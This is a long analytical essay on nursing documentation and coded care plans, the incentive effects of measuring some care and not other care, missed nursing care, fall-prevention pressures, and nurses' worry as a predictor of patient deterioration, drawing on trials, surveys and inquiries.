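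Legal worries also seem to influence what nurses write. *Electronic Documentation Practice and Its Correlated Factors Among Medical-Surgical Nurses* surveyed 379 nurses in Texas. Of ten statements, the one that nursing notes are meaningful and give legal protection had the highest average score, 4.66, slightly above the 4.53 for the statement that proper documentation improves patient safety. The nine nurses interviewed for *Voices From the Frontline* also saw documentation as legal protection, and complained of too little time and inconsistent practices. A nurse who writes with a lawsuit in mind has more reason to chart doses and checks than comfort, and she might also keep a doubt or a disagreement out of the notes. This is a plausible inference from what nurses say about the law, but neither source measures how often it happens.

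A fairer test of what can't be specified would remove these obstacles and see what was still missing. Researchers could give nurses enough time, a form that suited the work and a promise that nobody would use their answers against them, then ask about particular patients. The Norwegian ward came closest to this, and its nurses typed in much of what the codes lacked. By contrast, *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities*, which examined nursing notes on Korean patients after gallbladder removal, found mostly similar, standard statements and very little free text about the individual. Standard statements are quicker to enter, so the lack of free text is weak evidence that the nurses noticed nothing particular about their patients.

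Inferring what can be specified from what is recorded can also fail in the other direction, because nurses can record things that nobody could have specified beforehand. Allen thinks that checklists and standard pathways are valuable but will never control all of the work, because so much of it responds to events. On Friday evening the nurse can easily write that she sent the woman's tablets on by taxi because the pharmacy was late and the ambulance could not wait, but nobody could have put that in the plan on Monday.

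## Where did writing care down succeed?

Some care can be planned in advance because it doesn't change from day to day. A central line is a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria that travel along it can cause a fatal blood infection. In 2004 intensive care units across Michigan adopted five rules for these lines. Staff were to wash their hands, use full sterile clothing and drapes, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the line in the groin where possible, and take it out once the patient no longer needed it.

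Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues published the results in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006). Across 103 intensive care units, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

Besides handing out a list, the units kept the supplies together on a cart, gave staff regular figures on infections, and authorised nurses to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. That last rule is a procedure that also sets a priority, putting the patient's safety above deference to the doctor. It includes its own exception, so a junior nurse doesn't have to settle the matter alone at the bedside. The rule was probably easy to write because few doctors would openly argue for the opposite priority.

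The Michigan study had no control group, and later attempts to repeat it gave mixed results. Jill Marsteller and colleagues randomised 45 American units to start the programme at once or later, and reported in 2012 that the rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 in the first group and from 2.7 to 2.2 in the second. In England, Julian Bion and colleagues introduced a similar programme in stages in about 200 adult units, and reported in 2013 that the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.5. But the decline did not speed up after units received the training, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, so something other than the programme probably caused much of the improvement. Mary Dixon-Woods and other ethnographers who visited the English units found that many staff believed they were already following the rules, and that units differed in how they took blood samples and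 decided which infections to count. Even the measured infection rates therefore depended partly on local judgement.

### Trials of coded care plans

It has been harder to show that the nursing classifications help patients. In *Effectiveness of a Standardized Nursing Process Using NANDA International, Nursing Interventions Classification*, Rodríguez-Suárez, González-de la Torre and colleagues (2023) searched for studies of care planned with NANDA-I, NIC and NOC and found 17 that met their criteria. Eleven concerned health outcomes, and the other six tested whether particular signs and risk factors were associated with particular diagnoses. None measured patient satisfaction.

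Five of the 17 were randomised trials. One tested a way of training nurses. The table gives the main results of the other four, with the reviewers' rating of how certain the evidence is.

| Patients | Care in the plan | Result with the plan | Result in the control group | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 older people with a hip fracture | Training in regular toilet habits | 25.5% incontinent at six months | 49% | High |
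| 118 older people with high blood pressure | Fall prevention | 6.9% fell | 20.0% | Low |
| 74 psychiatric outpatients | Several interventions for anxiety | NOC anxiety score improved by 24 points | 11 points | Low |
| 106 malnourished patients | Dietary counselling | NOC score for knowledge of the diet rose by 1.57 points | 0.22 points | Low |

The result for hip fractures is impressive, since nurses would need to train only about four patients to prevent one case of incontinence at six months. These trials suggest that toilet training and fall prevention work, and that nurses can deliver them from a description on a list. But they can't show that the codes contributed anything, because they compared a nursing programme with ordinary care rather than with the same programme written in plain words.

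A Spanish study of 23,488 people with diabetes came closer to testing the codes themselves. Some health centres planned care with the three classifications, while others recorded it in the usual non-standard way. Over two years, the share of patients with well-controlled blood sugar rose significantly in the coded group, from 47.6% to 55.2%. But systolic blood pressure control improved significantly only in the other group. The study was not randomised, so even these modest differences may have had other causes.

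Whether coded care appears to succeed also depends on the scale used to measure it. In a Turkish trial with 62 incontinent women in nursing homes, NOC scores rose by more than a point after nurses followed a coded plan. *Impact of standardized nursing terminologies on patient and organizational outcomes* (Bertocchi, Dante and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same trial found no significant difference between the treated and untreated women in severity of incontinence, symptoms or quality of life. Nurses may be too generous when they follow a plan and then score its success on the matching scale, or the women may have improved in ways the other scales did not detect.

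Even the high ratings need some care. Rodríguez-Suárez and colleagues also rated highly a study of 101 surgical patients with trouble clearing their airways, but several of the effects they list for it fall outside their own confidence intervals. That is impossible, so there must be an error in either the study or the copying. The reviewers conclude that, outside a few specific settings, nobody can yet say that using the three lists makes nursing more effective.

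Bertocchi and colleagues, funded by the NANDA Foundation, searched more broadly and found 53 studies of the terminologies that the American Nurses Association recognises, but could pool only seven. The best results came from programmes in which nurses used the Omaha System, a list that grew out of home visiting in Nebraska, to look after people who had just left hospital. Patients knew more about their condition, and their odds of readmission roughly halved. The certainty of the pooled evidence was low or very low.

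### A risk scale against a nurse's judgement

Pressure ulcers allow a more direct test of written rules against nurses' own judgement. They form when a patient lies or sits too long in one position, and hospitals often ask nurses to estimate the risk with a scale. The Waterlow scale, for example, gives points for factors such as age, build, continence and mobility, and the nurse is expected to take precautions if the total is high.

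Joan Webster and colleagues, in *Pressure ulcers: effectiveness of risk-assessment tools* (2011), randomly assigned 1,231 patients in an Australian hospital to assessment with the Waterlow scale, the simpler Ramstadius scale, or nurses' judgement alone. New ulcers developed in 7.5%, 5.4% and 6.8% of patients respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. A smaller trial in Saudi Arabia compared the Braden scale plus training with training alone and with neither. New ulcers developed in 22%, 22% and 15% of patients, again with no significant difference. Zena Moore and Declan Patton could include only these two trials in their 2019 Cochrane review, and they rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty.

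The trials don't show that experienced nurses beat the scale, as Benner's theory might lead one to expect, or that the scale beats them, as Paley's warning about intuition suggests. They also don't show that the scales are inaccurate, because a nurse who already knows that a patient is frail will turn him whether or not she adds up his points. *The Norton Scale at Admission Improves APACHE II-Based Mortality Prediction*, a 2026 study of 5,775 intensive-care patients, found that an older pressure-ulcer scale helped to predict death even after allowing for a standard medical score of how ill the patient was. A short form can therefore hold real information about a patient without improving his care, if his nurse would have acted on the same information anyway.

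### What a count of diagnoses predicts

Advocates of coding now rely heavily on prediction. Cesare, Gray and Cocchieri (2026), in *Stop Silencing Nursing Complexity*, argue that hospitals pay for and plan care using medical groupings that hide how much nursing a patient needs. They write that the variation in length of stay left unexplained by medical data "shrinks dramatically" when researchers add coded nursing data.

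One of the studies they cite, *Nursing Diagnoses as Predictors of Hospital Length of Stay* (D'Agostino, Vellone and colleagues, 2019), found a more modest result. It followed 2,190 patients on four wards of a large hospital in Rome. Nurses assessed each patient within 24 hours of admission, and software suggested diagnoses for them to accept or reject. Patients with more diagnoses stayed longer, even after the researchers adjusted for age, severity, other illnesses and type of admission. The full model explained 33% of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale). The standardised coefficient for nursing diagnoses was 0.15, and squaring it gives the most that the diagnoses could have added by themselves, which is about two of those 33 percentage points.

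The editorial also cites *Determinants of prolonged hospitalization in children*, a study of 1,538 young patients, to support the stronger claim that nursing actions are the best independent predictor of length of stay. But the causation may run the other way, because a child who stays for two weeks gives nurses more days to record actions than one who stays for two days. A count over the whole stay therefore partly measures its length. Diagnoses made on the first day avoid this problem.

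In *Enhancing the performance of predictive models for Hospital mortality*, Sanson, Welton and colleagues used data from the same Roman wards and the same six months to predict which patients would die. Of the 2,301 patients, 93 died. The researchers measured accuracy with the c-statistic, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived (0.5 is no better than guessing). The most complete medical model scored 0.882, and adding the number of nursing diagnoses raised this to 0.891.

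The paper describes the effect as a 45% increase in the odds of death for each additional diagnosis. However, the researchers had replaced the count with its square root to make the data better behaved, so the 45% applies to a rise of one in the square root, for instance from four diagnoses to nine. Going from four to five raises the odds by about 9%. *Relationship Between Nursing Diagnoses, Mortality and Length of Stay in the ICU* (de Santana Neto, García and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 904 admissions to a Brazilian intensive care unit, with 13.6% higher odds of death per diagnosis after adjusting for age, sex and severity. It found no significant link with length of stay.

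The coded nursing diagnoses are more useful than their small gain in accuracy suggests, because they are available on the first day. Hospitals calculate the medical scores in the Roman study only after the patient has left or died. When Sanson and colleagues used only what staff could know on the first day, adding the number of nursing diagnoses raised the c-statistic from 0.823 to 0.855. A ward could use that number to decide which patients to watch more closely, although none of these studies tested whether doing so saves lives.

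Codes may not be the only way to get this information. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, a study of 27,477 intensive-care patients, adding the emotional tone of nurses' free-text notes raised a similar measure from 0.809 to 0.819, about the same gain as the codes gave in Rome. The gain is smaller still for predicting costs. In *Nursing Process Data for Health Care Cost Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2026), Company-Sancho, González-Chordá and Orts-Cortés added 789 nursing variables to models of health spending on 1.69 million people in the Canary Islands. The share of variation explained rose from 50.2% to 50.6% for total cost, and from 21.6% to 24.0% for hospital care. Only 2.7% of the people had a complete nursing record, so fuller coding might have improved the predictions more.

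### Would two nurses choose the same code?

Prediction from a simple count of diagnoses can work even when nurses disagree about which diagnoses apply. Suppose one nurse records "anxiety" and "ineffective breathing pattern" for a breathless, frightened man, while a colleague records "fear" and "impaired gas exchange". A model that only counts diagnoses will treat the two records as identical, because each contains two. But a researcher who wanted to know how many frightened patients the ward had would get a different answer from each nurse's records.

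Margaret Lunney, an American nurse who studied diagnostic accuracy for decades, found that nurses often interpreted the same written case in widely different ways. Rodríguez-Suárez and colleagues add that nursing still has no gold standard for a correct diagnosis. Researchers must therefore compare nurses with one another or with a panel of experts, who may share the nurses' habits. Sanson and colleagues did not measure agreement between nurses on the Roman wards. They reasoned that it should have been good because every nurse used the same software, but nurses could also have agreed by accepting its suggestions.

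Training seems to help. In the fifth randomised trial in the 2023 review, Maria Müller-Staub and colleagues taught one group of Swiss nurses to question their own reasoning as they moved from signs to diagnosis, intervention and outcome, while another group discussed cases in the traditional way. Scores for the quality of recorded outcomes rose from 1.53 to 3.77 in the trained group and fell from 2.02 to 1.94 in the other. Having the lists was evidently not enough, so a good coded record depends on the nurse's judgement.

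### When lists help

Codes can fail to show a benefit even when the result is physical, agreed and easy to observe, and they may work when it is not. Central lines and continence after a hip fracture fit that description, and codes succeeded for both. Pressure ulcers fit it too, but the scales had no detectable advantage there. Anxiety is neither physical nor easy to observe, yet the trial in which nurses used coded interventions for it had a positive but uncertain result.

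How much a list adds for its reader explains more of the cases. Michigan's five rules reminded trained staff of steps they already accepted but sometimes skipped, and gave nurses the authority to insist on them. In England, where many staff thought they were already doing the steps, training made no visible difference to the trend. A pressure-ulcer scale likewise adds little for a nurse who has noticed that her patient can't turn over. On this account, a list helps most when it draws attention to something people would otherwise miss, and it can do this without replacing their judgement about what to do next. The explanation is tentative because it was proposed after the results were known, and the trials were not designed to test it.

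Some kinds of physical care lack good evidence on which to base written guidance. *The development of nursing-sensitive indicators* (Gormley, Connolly and Ryder, 2024) cites a review of nursing care for eating, toileting, movement and hygiene that found the research too weak to support guidelines. A committee could easily write "Help the patient to eat", but would struggle to say which way of helping a man with dementia to chew and swallow works best. The difficulty is a lack of research, and may have little to do with nurses being unable to express what they know.

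Gormley and colleagues focus mainly on nursing-sensitive indicators, which are measures of patients' health or care that hospitals use to judge nursing. In 2003 an American standards body, the National Quality Forum, endorsed 15 of the 150 indicators it considered, including falls, pressure ulcers and central-line infections. Only three concerned what nurses do for patients, all about advice to stop smoking. An earlier set from the American Nurses Association had included patients' satisfaction with their care, but the association chose its indicators partly because hospitals already collected the data. Choosing indicators this way makes physical harm seem especially suited to measurement, when it may simply be what hospitals were already counting.

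They also conclude that NIC, NOC and the international classification do not fully cover person-centred care, which responds to a patient's own needs and choices. They object that a coded diagnosis comes with a fixed set of interventions and leaves "no room" for the individual. This overstates how rigid the lists are, since NIC leaves its activities open and the Norwegian nurses added whatever their patients needed. The objection is more accurate about how busy hospitals use the lists, and it matches INKA's complaint about identical care plans.

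The trials can't show whether coded plans make care less personal, because almost nobody has studied the question. Bertocchi and colleagues later searched for studies linking standard terminologies with care that nurses left unfinished. They found 149 records but could include none, according to *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, a survey of nursing reviews in which no studies qualified. The existing evidence can't show whether coded plans reminded nurses to comfort patients or took up the time they needed to do it.

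## What happens to unmeasured care when measured care is rewarded?

A nurse who runs out of time has to leave something undone, whether or not her hospital uses codes. Researchers use the term "missed care" for care that a patient needs but nurses omit or delay. Blaming a code or a payment rule for missed care requires knowing what care would be missed without it.

### What nurses leave undone

*The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* (Griffiths, Recio‐Saucedo and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies of missed care, mostly on general hospital wards. Five of the studies used a questionnaire that asks nurses which of 13 necessary activities they left undone on their last shift for lack of time. Nurses most often left out comforting and talking with patients, and least often left out treatments and procedures. In six studies that used a different, 24-item questionnaire,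 nurses most often missed walking with patients and least often missed blood sugar checks. In a Swiss survey, emotional support was the most often missed of 32 items.

The share of nurses who had left out comforting or talking ranged from 46% to 82%, with Germany the highest. The review gives the 46% as England's figure, but it cites a study that its own table lists as Swedish. *Patient satisfaction with hospital care and nurses in England* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2018) reports 65% for England, from a 2010 survey of 2,963 nurses.

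Newer surveys had similar results. *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals* (Bae, 2025) analysed 264 South Korean nurses' answers from 2022. *Nurses’ and older patients’ perspectives on missed nursing care* (Connolly, Matthews and Kirwan, 2025) reported a 2024 survey of 151 nurses and 145 older patients at an Irish hospital.

| Survey | Often missed | Seldom missed |
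|---|---|---|
| England, 2010 (Aiken and colleagues) | Comforting or talking 65%, teaching patients and families 52% | Treatments and procedures 11%, pain management 7% |
| South Korea, 2022 (Bae) | Turning patients 64.4%, walking 59.0%, emotional support 50.5% | Vital signs 10.5%, fluid intake and output 6.4% |
| Ireland, 2024 (Connolly and colleagues) | Walking 41.7%, mouth care 41.5% | Medicines on time 16.2%, care of drip sites 15.6% |

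The rows are not comparable, because the English nurses reported on their last shift while the others said what nurses missed at least occasionally. *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services* (Pragosa, Roque and colleagues, 2026) found that under 7% of nurses in Portuguese emergency departments had finished all the necessary care on their last shift, in both 2018 and 2022. Comforting patients was again among the most common omissions, while nurses mostly kept up medication and technical procedures.

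Connolly and colleagues suggest that nurses are less likely to miss care that hospitals routinely document and audit. This would be expected if codes drew nurses away from unmeasured care, but also if nurses sensibly put the most urgent care first. A missed blood sugar check can kill a diabetic patient overnight, while a missed conversation is rarely fatal. Griffiths and colleagues accept that nurses may have sound reasons to put clinical care first. Nurses may also miss care such as walking with a frail patient because it takes a long time and may need two people.

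A few items help to separate these explanations. Adequate documentation ranked third among the 13 items that nurses left undone, which counts against the idea that they protect whatever leaves a record. Turning a patient every two hours is easy to specify and helps prevent pressure ulcers, which many hospitals count, yet the Korean nurses missed it more than anything else. So a clear written instruction is not enough to protect an act. Whether somebody notices the omission quickly may matter more. A missed blood pressure reading leaves a gap at a fixed hour on the chart, but the chart doesn't show that a patient's mouth is dry.

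All these figures depend on people's memory and judgement, and Griffiths and colleagues found no study that checked them against objective records. In Ireland, 64.4% of patients reported missed mouth care, well above the nurses' figure. The questionnaires also capture only the kinds of care they list. Connolly and colleagues compared theirs with a framework of fundamental nursing care and found that the nurses' version covered none of its relational acts, such as being compassionate or helping a patient to stay calm, so nurses who had no time for these acts could not report it there.

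Patients seem to notice missed care in general. Aiken and colleagues found that where English nurses missed one more type of care on average, the odds that a patient rated the care excellent were 22% lower. They found no clear link between missed care and whether patients felt that staff always treated them with respect and dignity, though one might have expected the link to be strongest there.

### Too little time, or the wrong record?

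These surveys were not designed to detect an effect of codes. *Strengthening tRansparent reporting of reseArch on uNfinished nursing CARE*, a reporting guideline, adopts a definition of unfinished care as a problem of "time scarcity". *Antecedents of unfinished nursing care*, a review of the causes researchers have studied, lists staffing, workload, overtime, the nurse's experience and the patient's condition, among others. The list does not include the recording system or how the hospital earns its money.

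*Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing* reports that a review of standard terminologies and unfinished care found no eligible studies, so the review doesn't fill the gap. Only one paper reached the full-text stage, and it did not clearly connect the two topics. The review searched three databases and accepted only papers in English and Italian, so it could have missed a study or two, but probably not a substantial literature.

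A shortage of nurses doesn't fully explain missed care either. Griffiths and colleagues calculate that, in England, 89% of nurses on the worst-staffed wards reported some missed care, compared with 75% on the best-staffed wards. They conclude that low staffing cannot account for most missed care. Aiken and colleagues estimate that a nurse with 12 patients left out 4.4 of the 13 types of care, and a nurse with four patients still left out 3.2.

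Ivziku, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Patient‐Count and Perceived Workload Associations With Missed Nursing Care*, surveyed 213 Italian nurses straight after their shifts. The nurses reported an average of 6.5 missed activities per shift, with no clear link to the number of patients assigned to them. Nurses who generally worked at a more hurried pace reported more missed care, but individual nurses did not report noticeably more on shifts that were more hurried than usual for them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and most nurses contributed only a few shifts. If this pattern holds up, lasting differences between nurses or wards matter as well as the pressure of a particular shift. One such difference could be what managers check and reward, though the surveys don't show that this has an effect.

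### A model of the nurse's choice

The standard economic account of how the effect would work comes from a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker divides her effort between several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for her attention, rewarding the measured ones discourages her from working on the others, because every hour she spends on unmeasured work loses her some of the reward. They discussed teachers, who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on pupils' test scores.

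Suppose, for example, that a nurse has 10 hours to divide between charted tasks and comforting patients. If she spends *m* hours on charted tasks and *u* hours on comforting, the benefit to her patients is √*m* + √*u*. The square roots mean that each further hour on a task helps less than the hour before it. The benefit is greatest when a little more time would add the same benefit on either task. This happens at five hours each, for a total benefit of √5 + √5, or about 4.47.

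Now suppose her manager rewards charted work. She still cares about her patients, but each charted hour is also worth an extra amount *b* to her, in the same units as the benefit. She therefore tries to maximise √*m* + √*u* + *bm*. She moves time into charted work until the last bit of comforting she gives up is worth as much to her patients as the last bit of charted work plus the reward, or in symbols:

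1/(2√*u*) = 1/(2√*m*) + *b*

| What the nurse cares about | Charted hours | Comfort hours | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients only | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Patients, plus 0.1 per charted hour | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Patients, plus 0.3 per charted hour | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.04 |
| Charted hours only | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The small reward costs patients only about 2% of the benefit, although comforting falls by 40%. Near the best division an hour is worth almost the same on either task, so moving a few hours does little harm. The larger reward costs nearly 10%, and the last row costs 29%. A manager who looks only at charted hours sees an improvement at every step. What limits the damage in the middle rows is the nurse's own concern for her patients, which nobody measures or pays for. (Researchers have proved a more general theorem about AI systems whose rewards leave something out.)

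The example assumes that the nurse divided her time perfectly before the reward. If she had been spending three hours on charted tasks and seven on comfort, a reward that moved her to five and five would have helped her patients. Rewarding hand washing before a central line goes in may help patients in a similar way, because staff sometimes skipped it.

It also assumes that the two tasks compete. The nurse who calmed the frightened man did so while she checked his drip, so a reward for checking drips might have brought her to his bedside more often and led to more comforting. How much tasks compete depends on the work. A nurse can explain the beeping while she checks a drip, but typing up the check at a desk takes time she could spend sitting with the man.

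Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if other parts of the job are easy to measure. They also suggested dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under a strong incentive and another does the rest. A hospital could do this by having aides wash and talk to patients, but it would then lose what, according to Nelson and Gordon, a nurse learns while washing a patient.

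### Falls, and patients kept in bed

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying American hospitals for the extra treatment of eight conditions that patients acquired during their stay, including serious injuries from falls. A later programme also cuts all Medicare payments to the worst-performing quarter of hospitals by 1%, according to *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The score used to rank the hospitals includes falls in hospital that break a hip.

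The hospital gains or loses the money, so a nurse can feel the incentive only through her managers. King, Pecanac and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants about how this felt. Managers sent them intense messages about reaching zero falls. The nurses became afraid of falls, tried to protect themselves and their unit, and restricted patients who might fall. *Overzealous in preventing falls, hospitals are producing an ‘epidemic of immobility’*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, recounts that after a fall, some nurses would not let patients move on their own.

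A patient who stays in bed is unlikely to fall that afternoon, but she may lose the strength to walk. *Nursing care for hospitalized older adults* warns that bed rest and similar restrictions can lead to functional decline, unstable posture and longer stays. If she falls at home a week after discharge, the hospital's count of ward falls will not include it.

Nurses had reasons to fear falls besides the payment rule. One nurse quoted in *Nurses using physical restraints*, a study based on group interviews, estimated that even a minor fall meant at least an extra hour of work to lift and reassure the patient, call a doctor, write the report and ring the family. Managers on her ward wanted 10% fewer falls, but also wanted staff to remove the restraints that nurses used to prevent falls.

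The interviews by King and colleagues are good evidence that some nurses kept patients from moving because of pressure to prevent falls, but they can't show how common this was or whether it increased after 2008. Physical restraint, one form of this practice, became less common. *Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints* reports that restraint use dropped from 1.6% to 0.6%, while falls declined modestly at best.

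But hospitals were also counting restraints, and had their own reasons to reduce them. Bed alarms, which sound when a patient tries to get up, were a less conspicuous option. In four hospitals in one system, the odds that nurses used an alarm more than doubled after the rule changed, while orders for restraints fell. *Alarm with care*, the plan for a trial aimed at reducing alarm use, describes alarms as an unproven strategy that hospitals relied on more and more after the payment rules came in. Alarms don't physically restrain patients, but a patient who sets one off every time she stands up may well stop trying.

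None of these studies reports how much patients walked before and after 2008, which would settle the matter. Patients in the control group of *A randomized trial of a behavioral intervention* spent about 21 hours a day in bed, but the trial didn't compare them with patients from before the rule. The surveys of missed care are also evidence against blaming the rule for most of the immobility, because nurses often fail to walk with their patients in Italy, South Korea and Ireland, where Medicare doesn't pay hospitals.

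A large comparison of hospital units linked the rule with a faster decline in central-line infections and in urinary infections from catheters, but not with any significant change in injuries from falls or in pressure ulcers. This may be because hospitals already had a short list of steps that prevented line infections, whereas nobody had an equally reliable method for preventing falls. Staff would then have had a financial reason to follow the list for line infections, but to do whatever looked like prevention for falls.

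Paperwork can be mistaken for prevention. *Nursing care for hospitalized older adults* criticizes staff for putting more emphasis on calculating and recording fall-risk scores than on acting on the risks that could be changed. *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* cites a randomised trial in which hospitals dropped their scored screening tool, but nurses still assessed risk and chose precautions. Falls did not get worse, and staff spent less time on forms. The trials of pressure-ulcer scales had a similar result.

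Walking is not hard to specify or measure. A hospital could count how many times a day each patient gets out of bed, or use a step counter, and report the result next to the number of falls. Nurses would then have a reason to help patients walk safely. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* makes the related recommendation that hospital policies prioritise rehabilitation as well as the risk of falling. The two figures would still conflict for some patients, and somebody would have to decide whether a walk to the window is worth the risk of a broken hip to a woman of 85.

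### Care by the minute in Germany

Germany's long-term care insurance, which began paying benefits in 1995, used a measure that left out a well-known need. Until 2017 it graded people mainly by how many minutes of help they needed each day with personal care (washing, eating and moving around) and housework. The lowest of the three main levels required at least 90 minutes a day, more than 45 of them for personal care. Assessors had guideline times for each act, such as 20 to 25 minutes for washing the whole body.

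These rules worked much better for a man who could not use his legs than for a woman with dementia who could wash and dress herself but might leave the gas on or walk out into the snow. An assessor could count the minutes somebody spent prompting her to wash, but not the hours spent keeping an eye on her, because general supervision was not among the listed acts. Her daughter might give up her job to look after her, and the woman might still qualify for little or nothing.

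Parliament amended the scheme before replacing it. From 2002 people who needed a lot of supervision could claim up to €460 a year, and from 2008 up to €200 a month. The 2017 reform stopped counting minutes and introduced five grades, based on points for how independently a person manages in six areas of life. Self-care still has the largest weight, at 40%, but memory, communication and behaviour now count too. People with dementia who were already in the scheme generally moved up two steps, and people with only physical needs moved up one.

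The minutes measured what a person needed rather than what a nurse did, so the German case is weaker evidence about nurses' choices than about what a payer overlooks. The missing need wasn't tacit either, since relatives had been saying clearly for years, "Someone has to be with her all day." A broad definition of need would have cost more, which helps explain why the reform took so long. The reform also supports the use of codes, because Germany solved much of the problem with a better list.

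### Four hours at Stafford

The best-known British case is Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the care patients received there between 2005 and 2009, and reported in 2010 and 2013. Patients had lain in soiled sheets, without help to eat and with their drinks out of reach. Francis blamed this partly on managers' focus on meeting national targets for access, balancing the budget and winning foundation status, which gives a trust more independence.

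One of those targets required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that staff had regularly falsified waiting times to avoid missing it. The multitask model doesn't account for this because it assumes that a nurse can earn credit for charted work only by doing it. If she can also earn credit by entering a false time, the measure may improve while measured and unmeasured care both get worse.

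But the trust was also cutting posts to save money, and its wards were short of nurses. Aiken and colleagues note that the well-publicised reports on poor hospital care in England all named a shortage of nurses as a contributing cause. Because the cuts and the pressure over targets happened at the same time, nobody can say how much harm the targets did alone. Every other emergency department in England also had the four-hour target, and most did not have failures like Stafford's.

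The target may even have saved lives. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in 2018 that it shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, though it also led doctors to admit more people. This national estimate is compatible with what happened at Stafford, because long waits are dangerous and a target that shortens them can help on average while still doing harm in a hospital that has too few staff to meet it honestly.

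### Codes without a price on each act

Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation that the nurse Jos de Blok founded in 2006, largely separates coding from payment. When it started, Dutch home-care agencies commonly sold nursing, personal care and other help as separate products with separate rates, and sent different workers to deliver them. Buurtzorg's teams of up to 12 nurses do most of this work themselves and organise their own schedules. They record problems, interventions and outcomes in the Omaha System, but Buurtzorg has earned its money mainly from hours of care, not from the number or type of acts they code.

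A nurse at Buurtzorg gains nothing by coding an extra act, and loses nothing if she spends half an hour listening and records it in one line. She can use the codes to plan her visits and tell a colleague what to expect, much as the night nurse did on the Norwegian ward. In the model, Buurtzorg keeps the record but sets *b* close to zero.

The evidence on Buurtzorg's results is encouraging but limited. In a 2015 evaluation, the consultancy KPMG found that Buurtzorg used fewer hours of home care per patient than other providers, even after adjusting for differences between patients. Its total cost per patient, including hospitals, doctors and nursing homes, was about average. Buurtzorg also differs from its competitors in its training, small teams and lack of middle managers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how it uses codes. The low hours do suggest that payment wasn't the main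 influence on the nurses, because an hourly rate rewards longer and more frequent visits.

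## Can nurses' unspoken judgement be learned from their behaviour?

Most of the evidence so far depends on nurses describing their care in terms someone else chose. Researchers have also tried to use nurses' judgement without asking them to describe it in full, and much of this work concerns nurses' worry that a patient is getting worse. Worry is a good way to test whether Benner was right to trust experts' intuition, because it is usually clear within a day or two whether the patient has deteriorated.

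Many hospitals let nurses call for emergency help when they are worried about a patient, even if vital signs such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure look normal. But *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that what it means to worry "is not always clear". A hospital can ask the nurse how worried she is, ask what signs worry her, or infer her worry from how she keeps the patient's chart.

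### Asking for a number

At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, nurses on two medical and two surgical units scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again if it changed. Scores of 0 and 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and scores of 2 to 4 meant she did, with increasing worry or certainty. She did not have to give a reason. About 150 staff had helped design this "worry factor" in focus groups.

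*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports nurses' scores for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). A patient's risk of moving to intensive care was normally 0.15% a day. The risk was 2.6% when the nurse's score was 3 or 4, and 5.8% when the score was 4. The c-statistic for predicting a transfer within 24 hours was 0.92 with the scores in three groups and 0.964 with all five levels, better than most published scores based on vital signs.

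Three reviewers who did not know the scores also examined 492 episodes in which nurses had suspected deterioration, and confirmed 380 of them (77%). Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time and the others 79%, a difference Benner would expect. The reviewers looked only at patients whom a nurse had worried about, so these percentages don't measure how often nurses missed a decline.

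The nurses' worry may have helped cause the transfers it predicted. Nurses whose score rose to 2 or more nearly always called a doctor or another senior clinician, who could then arrange a transfer. But even when the score rose to 4, the clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

A second nurse scored the same patient in 611 patient-shifts. The two nurses gave the same score 70% of the time and agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time. The 93% is less impressive because nurses gave nearly all patients a 0 or a 1, and two people who always guessed "not deteriorating" would agree perfectly.

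### Putting the worry into words

A doctor who hears "she's a 3" over the phone knows the nurse is worried, but not what to look for. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) tried to find out what the worry consists of. They collected 170 terms from 18 studies, merged the synonyms into 37 signs, and sorted these under ten indicators. Seven are fairly concrete: changes in breathing, circulation, temperature or mental state, agitation, pain, and a failure to recover as expected. The other three are the patient saying he feels unwell, the nurse thinking he doesn't look right, and the nurse knowing something is wrong without being able to say why.

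Those last two were the most common, each appearing in 11 of the 13 qualitative studies, which explored what nurses notice and how they respond. Neither appeared in the five studies that analysed actual emergency calls made out of worry. Nurses may have had more concrete reasons when they called, or whoever had to write down a reason may have left the feeling out.

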